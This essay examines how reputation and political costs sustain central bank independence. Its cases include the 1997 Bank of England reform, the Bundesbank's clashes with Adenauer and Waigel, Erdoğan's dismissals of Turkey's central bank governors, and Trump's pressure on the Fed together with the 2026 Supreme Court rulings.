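Gordon Brown announced on 6 May 1997, four days after he became Chancellor, that the Bank of England would set interest rates. Spiegel (1997), in *British Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations*, compared ordinary and inflation-linked British government bonds, known as gilts, maturing in 2001, 2006 and 2016. He judged whether a movement was unusual by comparing it with movements over the 120 days before the event.

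| Gilts maturing in | Expected average inflation, 2 May | Expected average inflation, 6 May | Fall over the two weeks around the announcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 3.60 per cent | 3.45 per cent | 0.39 points |
| 2006 | 3.80 per cent | 3.57 per cent | 0.55 points |
| 2016 | 3.85 per cent | 3.51 per cent | 0.60 points |

The yield on the 2016 gilts fell in one day by ten times the standard deviation of earlier movements. Expected real interest rates barely changed, so almost all of the fall came from lower expected inflation. The effect was largest at the longest maturity, which suggests that investors expected the arrangement to last.

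Brown also raised interest rates by a quarter of a point that day. Spiegel argues in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation Expectations* that this does not explain the result, because Goldman Sachs had predicted a rise of at least that size. Independence was not a complete surprise either, since one analyst had written in March that Labour might grant it once an advisory committee had built up a good record. Bond prices would already have reflected some chance of the reform, so Spiegel treats his estimates as a lower bound. He ignores the extra yield that investors demand for bearing inflation risk, arguing that it is small and probably moves in the same direction as inflation.

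Chadha, Macmillan and Nolan also found, in *Independence Day for the "Old Lady"*, that medium- and long-term interest rates fell by about half a percentage point. They show that one would expect such a fall if policymakers had suddenly become much more averse to missing the inflation target, which makes the reform look like appointing Rogoff's conservative banker. The Independent reported at the time that the premium on British government debt over German debt fell by almost half a point, so the fall in British rates was not simply part of a general fall in European yields.

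The comparison with Germany raises a doubt that Spiegel does not fully address. An independent central bank was a condition of joining the euro, and investors thought Labour friendlier to the euro than the Conservatives had been. Some may have read the announcement as a step towards joining, in which case they were pricing the expected reputation of the future European Central Bank as well as the Bank of England's own.

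The law did not change until June 1998, so investors who bought gilts in May 1997 were relying on a minister's letter and the expectation that a new government with a very large majority would legislate as promised. They did not fully trust the commitment. Even after the announcement, expected inflation over the life of the 2016 gilts was a full point above 2.5 per cent, the target Brown confirmed in June, though some of that gap reflects the risk premium and the different price index that linked gilts use. Britain had also started from low inflation, so a one-day fall of about a third of a point in expected inflation should not be compared too closely with the fall of ten points or more in inflation that took Volcker three years and a deep recession.

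### A President's tweets, five minutes at a time

Donald Trump's public criticism of the Fed let researchers look for the opposite effect. *Threats to Central Bank Independence* (Bianchi, Kind and Kung, 2019) examines his tweets about the Fed that called for lower interest rates, from the start of his campaign in June 2015 to the end of his term in January 2021, excluding those that coincided with other related news. It measures expectations using federal funds futures, whose payoff depends on the average federal funds rate in a particular month, and compares the last price before each tweet with the first price at least five minutes after it. Little else is likely to have happened in so short a time.

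On average, a tweet lowered the expected federal funds rate by 0.26 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), equivalent to a one-percentage-point higher chance of a quarter-point cut. The effect grew with the horizon, from 0.16 basis points for contracts expiring after one to four Fed meetings to 0.64 for those expiring after eleven or twelve. Contracts expiring before the next meeting did not move, as expected, since the Fed normally changes its rate only at meetings. The total fall over all the tweets was 10 basis points for the shorter contracts and 27 for the longer ones.

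The average effect was 2.15 basis points when Bianchi and colleagues gave traders a whole day to react, about eight times the effect in the shorter window. Other news has more time to affect prices over a day, so the true figure is probably somewhere between the two. The main result's 647 observations are pairs of tweets and contracts, and one tweet can move several contracts, so the sample is effectively smaller than 647.

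Share prices rose within minutes of Trump's tweets, and monthly data show output and prices rising later. Share prices and output should have fallen if Trump tweeted when he had reason to expect bad economic news and traders were reacting to what his tweets revealed about the economy. The estimates also suggest that the Fed's actual rate fell. The pattern across horizons does not fit well with *Jawboning the Fed*, which found that political pressure had no effect on expected rates more than three months ahead.

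Market reactions to the tweets show that traders did not think the Fed entirely immune to the President, so its reputation for independence was incomplete. They do not show that investors punished him for the attacks. Treasury yields fell at every maturity up to thirty years, with the largest effect at around ten, and share prices rose. An earlier version of the study also listed higher breakeven inflation and signs of greater financial risk among its main results, but the summary of the 2022 revision mentions neither. A President who watched the markets would have concluded that attacking the Fed made borrowing cheaper and investors richer. Reputation deters such attacks only if investors expect them to lead to inflation they would mind. Inflation was below the Fed's target for much of the period, so investors had little reason to fear somewhat easier money.

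Bianchi and colleagues also studied public criticism of the Fed by three earlier administrations. Interest rates fell markedly after Presidents Johnson and Reagan criticised it, but not after a deputy Treasury secretary did so on behalf of George H. W. Bush. Transcripts of the Fed's meetings suggest this was partly because it wanted to be seen as independent. A central bank that values its reputation may find it harder to make a justified rate cut after a President has publicly demanded one.

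### The inflation of 2021 to 2023

In 2021, central banks faced high inflation across the rich countries for the first time in decades. Inflation reached 9.1 per cent in the United States in June 2022 and between 10 and 12 per cent in the euro area and Britain that October. The Fed was late to respond, keeping its rate close to zero until March 2022, when inflation was already about 8 per cent. It then raised the rate above 5 per cent within about fourteen months.

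In the spring of 2022, American households expected inflation of more than 5 per cent over the next year, but their forecast for the next five to ten years stayed close to 3 per cent. Ten-year breakeven inflation peaked at about 3 per cent in April 2022 and was near 2.3 per cent by the end of the year, when actual inflation was still above 6 per cent. People saw that prices were rising fast and still expected the Fed to bring inflation down. By the end of 2023 inflation had fallen to 3.4 per cent, and unemployment had stayed below 4 per cent all year.

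In *Institutions, Anchors, and Their Discontents*, Makhlouf (2026) contrasts the recent fall in inflation with the Volcker years. He is governor of Ireland's central bank and a member of the ECB's Governing Council, and he argues that the trust central banks had built up let them bring inflation down with less economic damage. Theory supports him, because unions and firms that expect inflation to return to target do not build the temporary rise into long contracts, so the bank does not have to cause a recession to change their expectations. But he has an obvious interest in the conclusion, and some of the fall would have happened under a less trusted bank, because energy prices and supply shortages, which had caused much of the inflation, also eased in 2022 and 2023. He says that central banks avoided a recession, though British output shrank slightly in the second half of 2023.

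The episode tested whether people trusted central banks to raise rates, and on the whole people did. It was a much weaker test of whether they trusted governments to allow the increases, because none of the three governments tried to overrule its bank. The Fed's reputation also made its delay less harmful than it might have been, which could tempt a trusted central bank to wait too long next time.

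### What the mechanism needs

Reputation can restrain a policymaker only if people can agree on what counts as a breach, and a published number makes this much easier. Until June 1997 the British inflation target was "2.5% or less", which the Treasury thought confusing because it could be read as a ceiling with no floor. Brown replaced it with exactly 2.5%. According to the Bank of England's *Quarterly Bulletin* (1997), the Governor would also have to write an open letter to the Chancellor whenever inflation was more than one percentage point above or below the target. Unions, pension funds and newspapers could all tell at the same time that the Bank had missed its target.

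People also have to notice a breach quickly. Price figures come out every month, and in Britain the committee agreed to publish its minutes, with each member's vote, within six weeks. In the example, if the public takes several years to notice that the government is inflating, it collects its 1.33 every year until then. The table gives the smallest w, the weight on next year relative to this one, that would keep the government honest.

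| Years before the public notices | If distrust is then permanent | If distrust then lasts one year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.63 | No weight is enough |
| 5 | 0.83 | No weight is enough |

Reputation works better in monetary policy than in fields where outsiders see results late or not at all, partly because inflation is hard to hide for five years.

The penalty has to arrive quickly and fall on whoever broke the promise. Bond traders repriced British debt within a day in 1997 and American interest rates within minutes of a tweet. A government with debt to refinance soon pays higher yields, usually while the same ministers are still in office. The tweets show that markets can also reward political pressure on a central bank, when investors welcome lower rates more than they fear the inflation that might follow. The attacks on central banks in Turkey and the United States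 since 2018 provide more evidence of how investors behave when inflation is already high.

Finally, the person deciding has to care about what happens several years later. A Fed governor with a fourteen-year term has more reason to care than a finance minister facing an election in the spring, which strengthens McCallum's case for a patient central bank. A political party that hopes to govern again may look further ahead than any of its ministers. But an emergency can make anyone care less about the future. Barro and Gordon expected governments to care much less about it in wartime, and so to inflate.

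## The political cost of attacking a central bank

Treasury yields fell and share prices rose when Donald Trump attacked the Fed on Twitter, so fear of investors cannot be the only thing that stops governments from interfering with their central banks. Interference can also lose a government votes, coalition partners and the goodwill of organised interests. Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the support a leader loses by publicly breaking a commitment. James Fearon made the idea prominent in 1994 in work on leaders who threaten a foreign country and then back down.

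### Who notices, and what they can do about it

Susanne Lohmann applied the idea to central banks in *Why Do Institutions Matter* (2003). She observes that politicians create central banks by a vote and can abolish them the same way, yet the banks still constrain them. In her view, economists had taken one of two extremes. Rogoff's model in effect makes the cost of overriding the bank infinite, while Adam Posen treats the institution as having no force of its own. She thinks the cost lies in between and depends on who is watching.

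Her illustration is a man who asks a woman over dinner how she would feel about marrying him. The two can later disagree about what, if anything, he promised, whereas a couple who say yes in church, in front of their relatives, cannot. Likewise, a minister who sacks the governor cannot dispute what he did, because everyone has seen it. Voters may then throw the government out, unions may demand higher wages, investors may move their money abroad, and other governments may stop cooperating on unrelated matters. All of these add to the repeal cost, *c* in the earlier example.

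Lohmann's audiences differ in how much they understand. Voters can inflict the heaviest punishment, but they notice only front-page news and rarely listen to excuses. Bank economists, union negotiators and academics follow the details and can tell a justified exception from a cynical one, but there are too few of them to decide an election. This matters in an emergency. In the earlier disaster that cut output by 6 per cent, overruling a rigid bank would have reduced the loss by 8.33. Voters who always imposed a penalty of 10 would prevent interference both in ordinary years and in the disaster. A better-informed audience could impose 10 in ordinary years and nothing in the disaster. Lohmann concludes that a good institution has several audiences, each watching a different part of it.

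Voters might not punish a government for causing inflation. Governments usually inflate to please voters, and people who have just found jobs have little reason to vote against the ministers responsible. Lohmann raised this problem in a 1998 conference paper, published in *The European Central Bank* (Meade 1999), and answered that voters punish inflation out of emotion. Older Germans remembered two hyperinflations, younger ones were proud of the postwar recovery, and both enjoyed the mark's buying power on foreign holidays. This may describe Germans well, but other countries may lack the national feeling that the theory depends on.

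### Adenauer in the Gürzenich hall

The Allied occupiers founded West Germany's central bank in 1948. In 1951, as the Allies prepared to give up legal control, the finance minister, Fritz Schäffer, tried to bring the bank under the government. According to *A State Within the State* (Berger and de Haan, 1997), he initially had the support of Chancellor Konrad Adenauer and of members of parliament from both the conservative parties and the Social Democratic opposition. The cabinet dropped his proposal mainly because lawyers doubted that the constitution allowed a bank owned by the federal states. A provisional law left the bank independent but let the government delay its decisions for eight days.

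That provisional law was still in force in mid-1955, when the bank raised interest rates and criticised the government's budget. The coalition was doing badly in the polls and was about to spend heavily before the 1957 election. In March 1956 the bank announced another increase, and the government used its eight-day veto for the first time. But the cabinet was split. Ludwig Erhard, the popular economics minister, wanted tighter money, and by now so did Schäffer, who had saved almost 4 per cent of national income for rearmament and did not want his colleagues to spend it on the election. The two quietly drafted a stabilisation programme with the bank and surprised Adenauer with it in mid-May. The next day they attended the bank's council meeting in Frankfurt and openly supported a further rate rise.

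Adenauer answered at a meeting of the country's most influential industrial lobby, in the Gürzenich hall in Cologne. He attacked the bank and both ministers, promised to block further tightening, and said the bank's independence should have limits when the bank ignored the Chancellor's guidelines. Almost every newspaper took the bank's side, as did financial-sector representatives and even small-business groups. By the end of May Adenauer had accepted both the programme and the bank's independence.

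Berger and de Haan call public opinion the most important restraint on Adenauer. Their evidence for 1956 comes from the reactions of newspapers and interest groups, not from opinion polls, and the revolt of two senior ministers would have hurt any Chancellor. Retreating also let Adenauer blame the bank and his ministers for expensive credit.

The 1957 Act that created the Bundesbank kept the independence granted by the provisional law. Parliament could amend the Act by a simple majority, whereas a change to the constitution needed two-thirds. Adenauer sought influence through appointments instead, and replaced the bank's leadership with Karl Blessing, whom people thought closer to industry. Blessing promised to pursue the same objectives as his predecessors, and by August 1959 the press was reporting that the government regretted choosing him. The public had reacted strongly to a speech but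 paid almost no attention to the debate on the Act. Lohmann reads this as a sign that voters can defend a central bank only against attacks they can see.

Several governments tested the Bundesbank's independence. Between January 1965 and May 1966 the bank raised its main lending rate from 3 to 5 per cent, although ministers had made their worries clear. One of the increases passed by ten votes to nine a month before an election. Berger and de Haan, who worked from the minutes of the bank's council, conclude that the bank always got its way on interest rates. In the late 1970s Chancellor Helmut Schmidt reportedly threatened to change the bank's status if it opposed his plan for a European exchange rate system. Roland Vaubel, an economist at Mannheim, says in *Comment on Susanne Lohmann* that Schmidt was bluffing and almost everybody knew it. But the bank did go along with the system, so the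 threat may have had some effect.

### The gold reserves, 1997

In May 1997 official forecasters reported that German tax revenue would fall far short of projections. This threatened Germany's chance of keeping its public deficit below 3 per cent of national income, which it had to do that year to join the euro. The finance minister, Theo Waigel, thought he could cover the shortfall with the Bundesbank's gold. The Independent reported in *Germany goes on gold raid to qualify for EMU* that the bank valued its 95 million ounces at about DM144 each, against a market price of about DM600. On 15 May Waigel flew to Frankfurt to tell the bank's council that he meant to change the Bundesbank Act, revalue the gold and use part of the paper profit, some DM40 billion, to reduce the government's debts, and he needed the transfer that year.

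On 28 May the Bundesbank publicly rejected the plan, saying it "could be construed as an attack on Bundesbank independence", the Los Angeles Times reported in *Bonn Fiscal Furor Tarnishes Hope for European Currency*. The article also described instant public suspicion that the government was manipulating its accounts. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and his coalition partners replied that they would change the law anyway, according to Business Standard's *Emu Future Thrown Into Confusion* (1997). The opposition prepared a motion demanding Waigel's resignation.

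Kohl's coalition had won the 1994 election by only ten seats. Over the following weekend two of its members of parliament sided with the Bundesbank, and The Independent reported that dozens more had told their whips not to rely on their votes. On 3 June, the day before the motion, Waigel settled with the Bundesbank's president, Hans Tietmeyer. Business Standard reported in *Bonn Backs Down Over Gold Reserve Revaluation* (1997) that the bank would revalue the gold in 1997 but hand over the proceeds only in 1998. The money would arrive a year too late for Waigel to use it for the test, but Germany met the deficit limit without it.

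The government backed down within three weeks, although no election was due for more than a year. The immediate punishment came from its own members of parliament, who presumably had their voters in mind. Investors' reaction was less clear, since the mark both rose and fell during the quarrel.

The episode is weaker evidence that Germans cared about independence. The Bundesbank's *Monthly Report* (1997) conceded that monetary policy could cope with a payout, depending on its size. Much of its case was that the manoeuvre would damage the credibility of the countries joining the euro, which many Germans already distrusted. Voters who disliked the euro or creative accounting had reason to be angry whatever they thought about central banks.

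### The part the states played

In Lohmann's account, German state governments give little attention to inflation but closely guard their right to appoint members of the Bundesbank's council. They resisted the federal government in 1955–57, when it wanted a more centralised bank, and again after reunification, when it wanted fewer seats for the states. Both times the federal government got roughly what it wanted, after a delay and some political damage, with little effect on the economy.

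Lohmann's 1998 article on the Bundesbank, which first circulated as *Federalism and Central Bank Autonomy* (Lohmann 1992), added a statistical test covering 1960 to 1989. She asked whether the bank loosened policy before elections when the government had more support in the Bundesrat, the chamber of the states. A government with allies there faced fewer veto players, so it could threaten the bank more convincingly. She found that the bank's independence in practice rose and fell with party control of the states, while its legal independence stayed secure.

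Vaubel disputes both Lohmann's statistics and her premise that the Bundesrat protected the Bundesbank's independence. Lohmann counted the government's supporting votes in the Bundesrat, although her theory called for the position of the deciding vote, and he argues that the corrected version explains no more than a simple election cycle does. He also notes that the Federal Constitutional Court remarked in 1962 that the lower house could change the Bundesbank Act without the Bundesrat's consent. If so, the states could not have stopped a repeal. He argues that voters protected the bank, because any government that abolished its independence would have suffered badly, perhaps disastrously, at the polls. Vaubel was defending a rival theory and offers no polling for this claim, but he is probably right that the legal obstacle was lower than Lohmann supposed.

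### Bankers, or a public that hates inflation

Posen argued in 1993 and 1995 that there is "no institutional fix for politics". In his account, banks oppose inflation because they lend at fixed rates and lose when prices jump. Where banks are politically strong, their support allows the central bank to be strict and also wins it legal independence. Their opposition to inflation would then explain both the independence and the low inflation, and a country that copied the law without that political support would gain nothing. Posen scored countries on features that should make financial opposition to inflation effective, such as a federal constitution and a legislature with few parties. The scores predicted both legal independence and low inflation, and once he included them, independence explained little more of the difference in inflation between countries.

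De Haan and Van 't Hag repeated Posen's test in 1995 with several indices of central bank independence, and his measures mattered only when they used Cukierman's index. German history does not fit Posen's argument neatly either. Financial firms backed the central bank in 1956, but so did newspapers and small businesses, and the 1951 attempt to take control of the bank failed largely because of a dispute about federalism.

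Another explanation focuses on the public rather than the bankers. Otmar Issing, then on the Bundesbank's directorate, wrote in 1993 that it was no coincidence that a people who had experienced two hyperinflations had chosen an independent central bank. The economist Bernd Hayo developed the argument in 1998 using opinion surveys from the European Community, and found that people in low-inflation countries reacted more strongly when prices began to rise. Such voters would demand both legal independence for the central bank and low inflation.

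Hayo recognised that causation could also run the other way, with people coming to expect stable money after decades of having it. Berger and de Haan offer some support for this. The Bundesbank worked hard to influence public opinion through its reports and press statements, and a survey they cite gave it a trust score of 2.1 on a scale of 3, against 0.6 for the federal government.

The best way to separate these accounts is to find cases where the law, the lobby and the public would lead to different outcomes. In Germany, foreigners wrote the 1948 law, and leading politicians of both main parties wanted to weaken it three years later. This suggests that a national consensus did not create the Bundesbank's independence, though it may have preserved it. In Italy, inflation averaged more than 10 per cent in the 1970s and 1980s and about 2 per cent in the first two decades of the euro, and Italian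 voters and bankers can hardly have changed that much. A defender of Posen or Hayo could reply that the ECB relied on support from Germany.

Japan is the hardest case for the view that voters value central bank independence for its own sake. Shinzo Abe won the 2012 election after promising to make the Bank of Japan fight the country's long stagnation, and his party then won repeatedly by landslides. Annelise Riles's *Financial Citizenship* reports that many citizens and people in the financial markets thought the ends justified the means. Kohl similarly overrode the Bundesbank in 1990 on the rate at which East Germans could exchange their marks. Members of the bank's council gave more than thirty interviews in its defence, but Kohl won the election that December. On this evidence, audiences punish interference mainly when they dislike its purpose.

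Surveys could test this directly by asking people who want lower interest rates whether they would still object if the government imposed them. If most would, the central bank has support that does not depend on agreement with its policies. If hardly any would, the audience cost is only the public's dislike of inflation, and a government could expect little trouble whenever voters thought rates were too high.

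### Recall and legitimacy

Milton Friedman thought central banks had too little to fear. In a remark that Vaubel quotes, he suspected that central bankers care most about "avoiding accountability" and "achieving public prestige". In a 1962 essay he objected that no democracy should give so much power to a body outside direct political control, and that independence scatters responsibility, so the bank and the government can each blame the other when things go wrong. He wanted the legislature to fix the growth of the money supply by law. Adenauer's comfortable retreat in 1956 supports Friedman's point about blame and shows that politicians can welcome the arrangement as much as central bankers do.

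Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, accepts much of the worry but still defends independence. He recalls that less than a decade before the Bank regained control of interest rates, the head of the Treasury warned its Governor against becoming an "overmighty citizen". In *Unelected Power*, Tucker (2019) complains that most monetary economists still justify independence by time inconsistency alone. He argues that an insulated agency works as a commitment only with public support and scrutiny. He would therefore delegate only an objective that people widely share and can monitor, and give it to a committee whose members have equal votes.

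Tucker sees such an agency as a trustee. The legislature hands it a task, stays out of the daily decisions, and can take the task back by passing another law. Revocability answers the democratic objection, because elected representatives can end the delegation whenever they are willing to vote publicly to do so. It also gives the bank a reason to keep explaining itself, since its independence lasts only as long as enough people want it to. Tucker fears change by stealth, through friendly appointments and "backseat driving", which lets politicians steer the bank without answering for the results.

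By this standard the ECB has too much protection, because voters in one euro country cannot change its statute on their own. Lohmann predicted in 1998 that frustrated citizens would turn to extremist parties and that the monetary union would eventually fail. The union has not failed, though she also thought the ECB would probably become more political than its designers intended.

One problem with Tucker's argument is that the political cost that stops a government from abusing its power to repeal also discourages it from using that power properly. If every change to the law frightened investors and angered voters, parliament's power to repeal would exist only in theory, and Friedman's complaint would stand. The arrangement therefore needs investors and voters who can tell an open reform from an attack on the bank, as Lohmann's better-informed audiences can. New Zealand's changes to its central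 bank law in 2018 and 2023, under governments of opposing parties, suggest that they sometimes can.

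## Independence under attack in Turkey and the United States

In an average year between 2010 and 2018, politicians put pressure on roughly one central bank in ten, almost always to loosen policy, according to a dataset of 118 banks that the economist Carola Binder published in 2021. A high score for legal independence gave little protection. Binder built the dataset from country reports that research firms sell to investors. These miss pressure that stays private, so the true rate is probably higher. Inflation tended to be higher where there was pressure, but analysts may also look harder for political trouble where prices are already rising, which would exaggerate the link.

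Most of these governments only complained, but President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan of Turkey dismissed three central bank governors in less than two years, and President Donald Trump became the first US president to try to dismiss a member of the Federal Reserve Board.

### Turkey: a decree, then three dismissals

Turkey strengthened its central bank's independence by law in 2001, during a financial crisis and under an IMF programme. The law made price stability the bank's main objective and barred it from lending to the Treasury. Governors served five-year terms. Inflation fell from almost 70 per cent at the end of 2001 to under 10 per cent in 2004.

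Erdoğan has long maintained, against nearly all economists, that high interest rates cause inflation. In May 2018, a few weeks before an election that would give Turkey an executive presidency, he told Bloomberg that he would take a larger part in monetary policy if he won. He won on 24 June. In the second week of July, a decree-law removed the governor's five-year term from the central bank statute, and a presidential decree let Erdoğan choose the governor and deputies for four-year terms. Parliament never voted on these changes, having given the cabinet a general power in May to adapt old laws to the new constitution. The clause that lets the bank choose its own instruments stayed in place.

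Investors sold the already weak lira in 2018, and it fell from about 3.8 to the dollar in January to about 7 in mid-August, during a dispute with the United States over a jailed American pastor. In September the bank raised its policy rate from 17.75 to 24 per cent over Erdoğan's objections, because fear of a currency collapse still outweighed his wishes. Inflation peaked at 25 per cent in October and then fell.

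| Governor | How the governor left | Policy rate on arrival and departure | Annual inflation just before departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murat Çetinkaya, from April 2016 | Erdoğan dismissed him on 6 July 2019 | 7.5 to 24 per cent | 15.7 per cent |
| Murat Uysal | Erdoğan dismissed him on 7 November 2020 | 24 to 10.25 | 11.9 |
| Naci Ağbal | Erdoğan dismissed him on 20 March 2021 | 10.25 to 19 | 15.6 |
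| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | Erdoğan replaced him in June 2023 and made him head of the banking regulator | 19 to 8.5 | 39.6 |
| Hafize Gaye Erkan | She resigned in February 2024 | 8.5 to 45 | 64.9 |
| Fatih Karahan | In office in December 2026 | 45, then 50 at the peak and 36 in late 2026 | |

Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya nine months before the governor's term ended, and later said Çetinkaya had ignored repeated requests to cut rates. His successor, Uysal, cut them from 24 to 8.25 per cent in ten months. Meanwhile, state banks sold the central bank's reserves to support the lira, more than $100 billion by most estimates. Uysal's successor, Ağbal, reversed course, and the lira recovered. Two days after Ağbal raised the rate to 19 per cent, Erdoğan dismissed him too. When markets opened the following Monday, the lira fell by as much as 15 per cent, and the yield on ten-year government bonds rose from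 about 14 to nearly 19 per cent in a day.

In the two-type model of reputation, people revise their opinion of a policymaker gradually. Investors in Turkey revised theirs over a weekend because they were judging Erdoğan, who had just dismissed a governor for doing what the law required. Kavcıoğlu, a former member of parliament for the ruling party, waited six months and then cut the rate from 19 to 14 per cent between September and December 2021, while inflation was about 20 per cent and rising. Erdoğan removed three other members of the rate-setting committee in October. The lira lost about 44 per cent of its value that year. Official inflation reached 36 per cent in December and 85.5 per cent in October 2022, when the bank was still cutting rates.

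### Why the costs did not stop Erdoğan

Inflation of 85 per cent is a much heavier penalty than any in the worked example, but a penalty deters only someone who expects it. If Erdoğan believed what he said, he saw no trade-off between cheap credit and stable prices, so an inflation forecast would not have deterred him. The advisers who might have changed his mind had seen him dismiss Ağbal and had reason to keep quiet.

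His government also weakened the market signals that a finance ministry normally receives. In December 2021 it promised to compensate savers who kept their money in lira if the currency fell by more than the interest they earned. This stopped the run on the lira and moved the exchange-rate risk to the state. The central bank lost 818 billion lira in 2023, largely because of this scheme. Regulators also required commercial banks that broke rules on lending and foreign-currency deposits to hold more government bonds. By the end of 2022 the government could borrow for ten years at about 10 per cent, although inflation was 64 per cent. Foreigners had sold nearly all their Turkish bonds by then, so few outside lenders were left to demand higher rates.

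Some voters gained, at least for a time. Output grew by more than 11 per cent in 2021 and more than 5 per cent in 2022. Borrowers repaid loans in money that had lost much of its value. Before the election of May 2023, the government raised the minimum wage by 50, 30 and then 55 per cent within about a year, and let more than two million people retire early. Erdoğan won the run-off with 52 per cent of the vote. An earlier defeat may have made matters worse, because a leader who thinks that high interest rates lose him votes will respond to an electoral setback by attacking the bank. Erdoğan's party lost the rerun of the Istanbul mayoral election on 23 June 2019, and he dismissed Çetinkaya two weeks later.

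A shortage of foreign currency seems to have changed President Erdoğan's policy in June 2023. The central bank's net reserves had fallen below zero for the first time in two decades, and having won the election, he could risk an unpopular change. He brought back Mehmet Şimşek, a former finance minister whom investors trusted, and the bank raised its rate from 8.5 to 50 per cent by March 2024. Erdoğan's party came second in that month's local elections, but he kept Şimşek.

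Rebuilding trust has taken much longer than losing it. Inflation peaked again at 75 per cent in May 2024, partly because the lira fell sharply once the bank stopped supporting it. After police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Ekrem İmamoğlu, in March 2025, the bank spent tens of billions of dollars to defend the lira and raised rates again. Hürriyet Daily News' *Türkiye's Central Bank cuts policy rate by 100bps to 36 percent* (2026) reported inflation of 29.73 per cent in September 2026, the first reading below 30 per cent since November 2021. Daily Sabah's *Türkiye's inflation edges back above 30%, but underlying trend eases* reported that it was back at 30.08 per cent by November and quoted Citi analysts on stubborn inflation expectations and renewed pressure on reserves.

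ENAG, a group of independent researchers, estimated annual inflation in November at 44.57 per cent, well above the official figure, according to Euronews' *Kasımda yıllık enflasyon* (2026). Karahan blames the war in Iran for much of the recent inflation, and in November he raised his forecast for the end of 2027 by 6 points, to 21 per cent, according to Daily Sabah's *Turkish central bank raises inflation forecasts citing war effects* (2026). Higher oil and gas prices must explain part of Turkey's inflation. But Bianet's *Turkey's inflation stands at 30% in November as essential expenses rise faster* (2026) puts inflation at 3.7 per cent in the euro area, which faces the same world energy prices, and at about 11 per cent in Ukraine, which is at war.

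### Trump, Powell and one Republican senator

Trump began his second term in January 2025 wanting lower interest rates. Jerome Powell, whom he had originally chosen as Fed chair, kept them steady because new tariffs were pushing up prices. On 17 April Trump wrote that Powell's termination "cannot come fast enough". After he attacked Powell again four days later, share prices fell by more than 2 per cent, the dollar reached a three-year low and the ten-year Treasury yield rose above 4.4 per cent. The next day Trump said he had no intention of firing Powell. In the University of Michigan's survey that month, households' forecasts of inflation over the next five to ten years rose to 4.4 per cent, but the tariffs probably explain most of the rise.

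On 16 July newspapers reported that Trump had shown Republican members of Congress a draft letter dismissing Powell. Within an hour the yield on thirty-year bonds rose by about a tenth of a percentage point, to above 5 per cent, while short-term yields fell. Investors apparently expected lower interest rates soon and higher inflation later. After Trump denied the plan, prices returned roughly to their earlier levels. In his first term, long-term yields had fallen when he attacked the Fed on Twitter. Investors probably reacted differently this time because they had since lived through the inflation of 2021 to 2023, and because a dismissal is a much stronger signal than a complaint.

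When Adriana Kugler resigned as a governor in August, Trump had an easier way to change the Board. He nominated Stephen Miran, one of his economic advisers, to replace her. Miran took leave from his White House post instead of resigning. The Senate confirmed him on 15 September by 48 votes to 47, with one Republican voting against.

By then Trump had also begun attacking Lisa Cook, a governor whom President Biden had appointed and whose term runs to 2038. On 20 August William Pulte, the head of a federal housing agency, published a letter accusing her of claiming two homes as her main residence in 2021 to get cheaper mortgages. Cook denies it, and her lawyers say she described one of the properties as a vacation home. Trump called for her resignation within half an hour of the letter's publication and announced her dismissal on 25 August. On 9 September a district judge ordered that she stay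 in office, and the appeal court left that order in place on 15 September, the day before a Fed meeting at which she voted. Markets hardly moved, with thirty-year yields rising by a few hundredths of a point and ten-year breakeven inflation staying at about 2.4 per cent.

On 11 January 2026 Powell announced in a video that the Justice Department had served the Fed with grand jury subpoenas and threatened to prosecute him over his Senate testimony about the cost of renovating the Fed's buildings. He said this was a consequence of setting rates without following the President's preferences. Ten-year yields rose only slightly, to about 4.2 per cent, and breakeven inflation stayed at about 2.3 per cent. The Senate was a bigger obstacle to Trump than the bond market. Thom Tillis, a Republican on the Banking Committee, said he would oppose every Fed nominee until the department settled the matter.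 Republicans held the committee by 13 seats to 11, so his vote could block a nominee there by producing a tie. Tillis had already decided not to seek re-election, so Trump had little leverage over him.

At the end of January, Trump nominated Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, to succeed Powell. The Justice Department later dropped its inquiry, and Warsh took over as chair in May. Vermeule thought the Senate protects a chair in much this way, through its say over the successor. One senator's threat was enough, but a similar threat would have been less believable from a member who hoped for Trump's support at the next election.

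### Two rulings on 29 June 2026

In two cases decided on the same day, the US Supreme Court ruled on the President's power to dismiss officials. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had challenged her dismissal. Six of the nine justices held that Congress may not limit the President to dismissing FTC commissioners "for cause", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld that limit. According to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026), Congress had created many other agencies on the assumption that the 1935 decision would protect them from the White House.

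In the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), five justices left Cook in her post while her lawsuit continues. Only Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both opinions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities. The government had argued that courts could not review the President's reasons, that almost any concern about a governor's conduct or integrity counted as cause, and that a court could not keep her in office during the case. Roberts rejected all three arguments because each would in effect let a President dismiss governors at will.

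The justices did not fully define "cause". Cook's lawyers wanted to limit it to inefficiency, neglect of duty, malfeasance or ineligibility, but Roberts thought that too strict. He required a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's work. A court must decide whether the stated reason shows unfitness or merely serves to obtain a "more congenial" replacement. He added that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal, governors would know it and it would affect how they voted.

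The Court decided the case on a narrower point. When Congress passed the Federal Reserve Act in 1913, it was settled law that an official with a fixed term and protection against removal had to be told the charges and given a chance to answer them. Trump's social media post calling on Cook to resign did not meet that standard. Roberts noted that Trump could try again using a proper procedure, and that nobody had yet established the facts about the mortgages.

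Roberts also held that protecting the governors is constitutional, although the government had not disputed it. Only Justice Clarence Thomas had argued otherwise. Roberts relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, chartered in 1791 and 1816, whose directors mostly answered to private shareholders. The National Law Review reports that the law professor Lev Menand doubts the comparison because those institutions were banks, whereas much of the Fed Board's work is regulating banks. Roberts would not say that Congress could give the Fed more regulatory powers remote from monetary policy. The law firm Jones Day (2026) concludes that how much executive power the Fed may exercise while its governors have this protection remains an open question.

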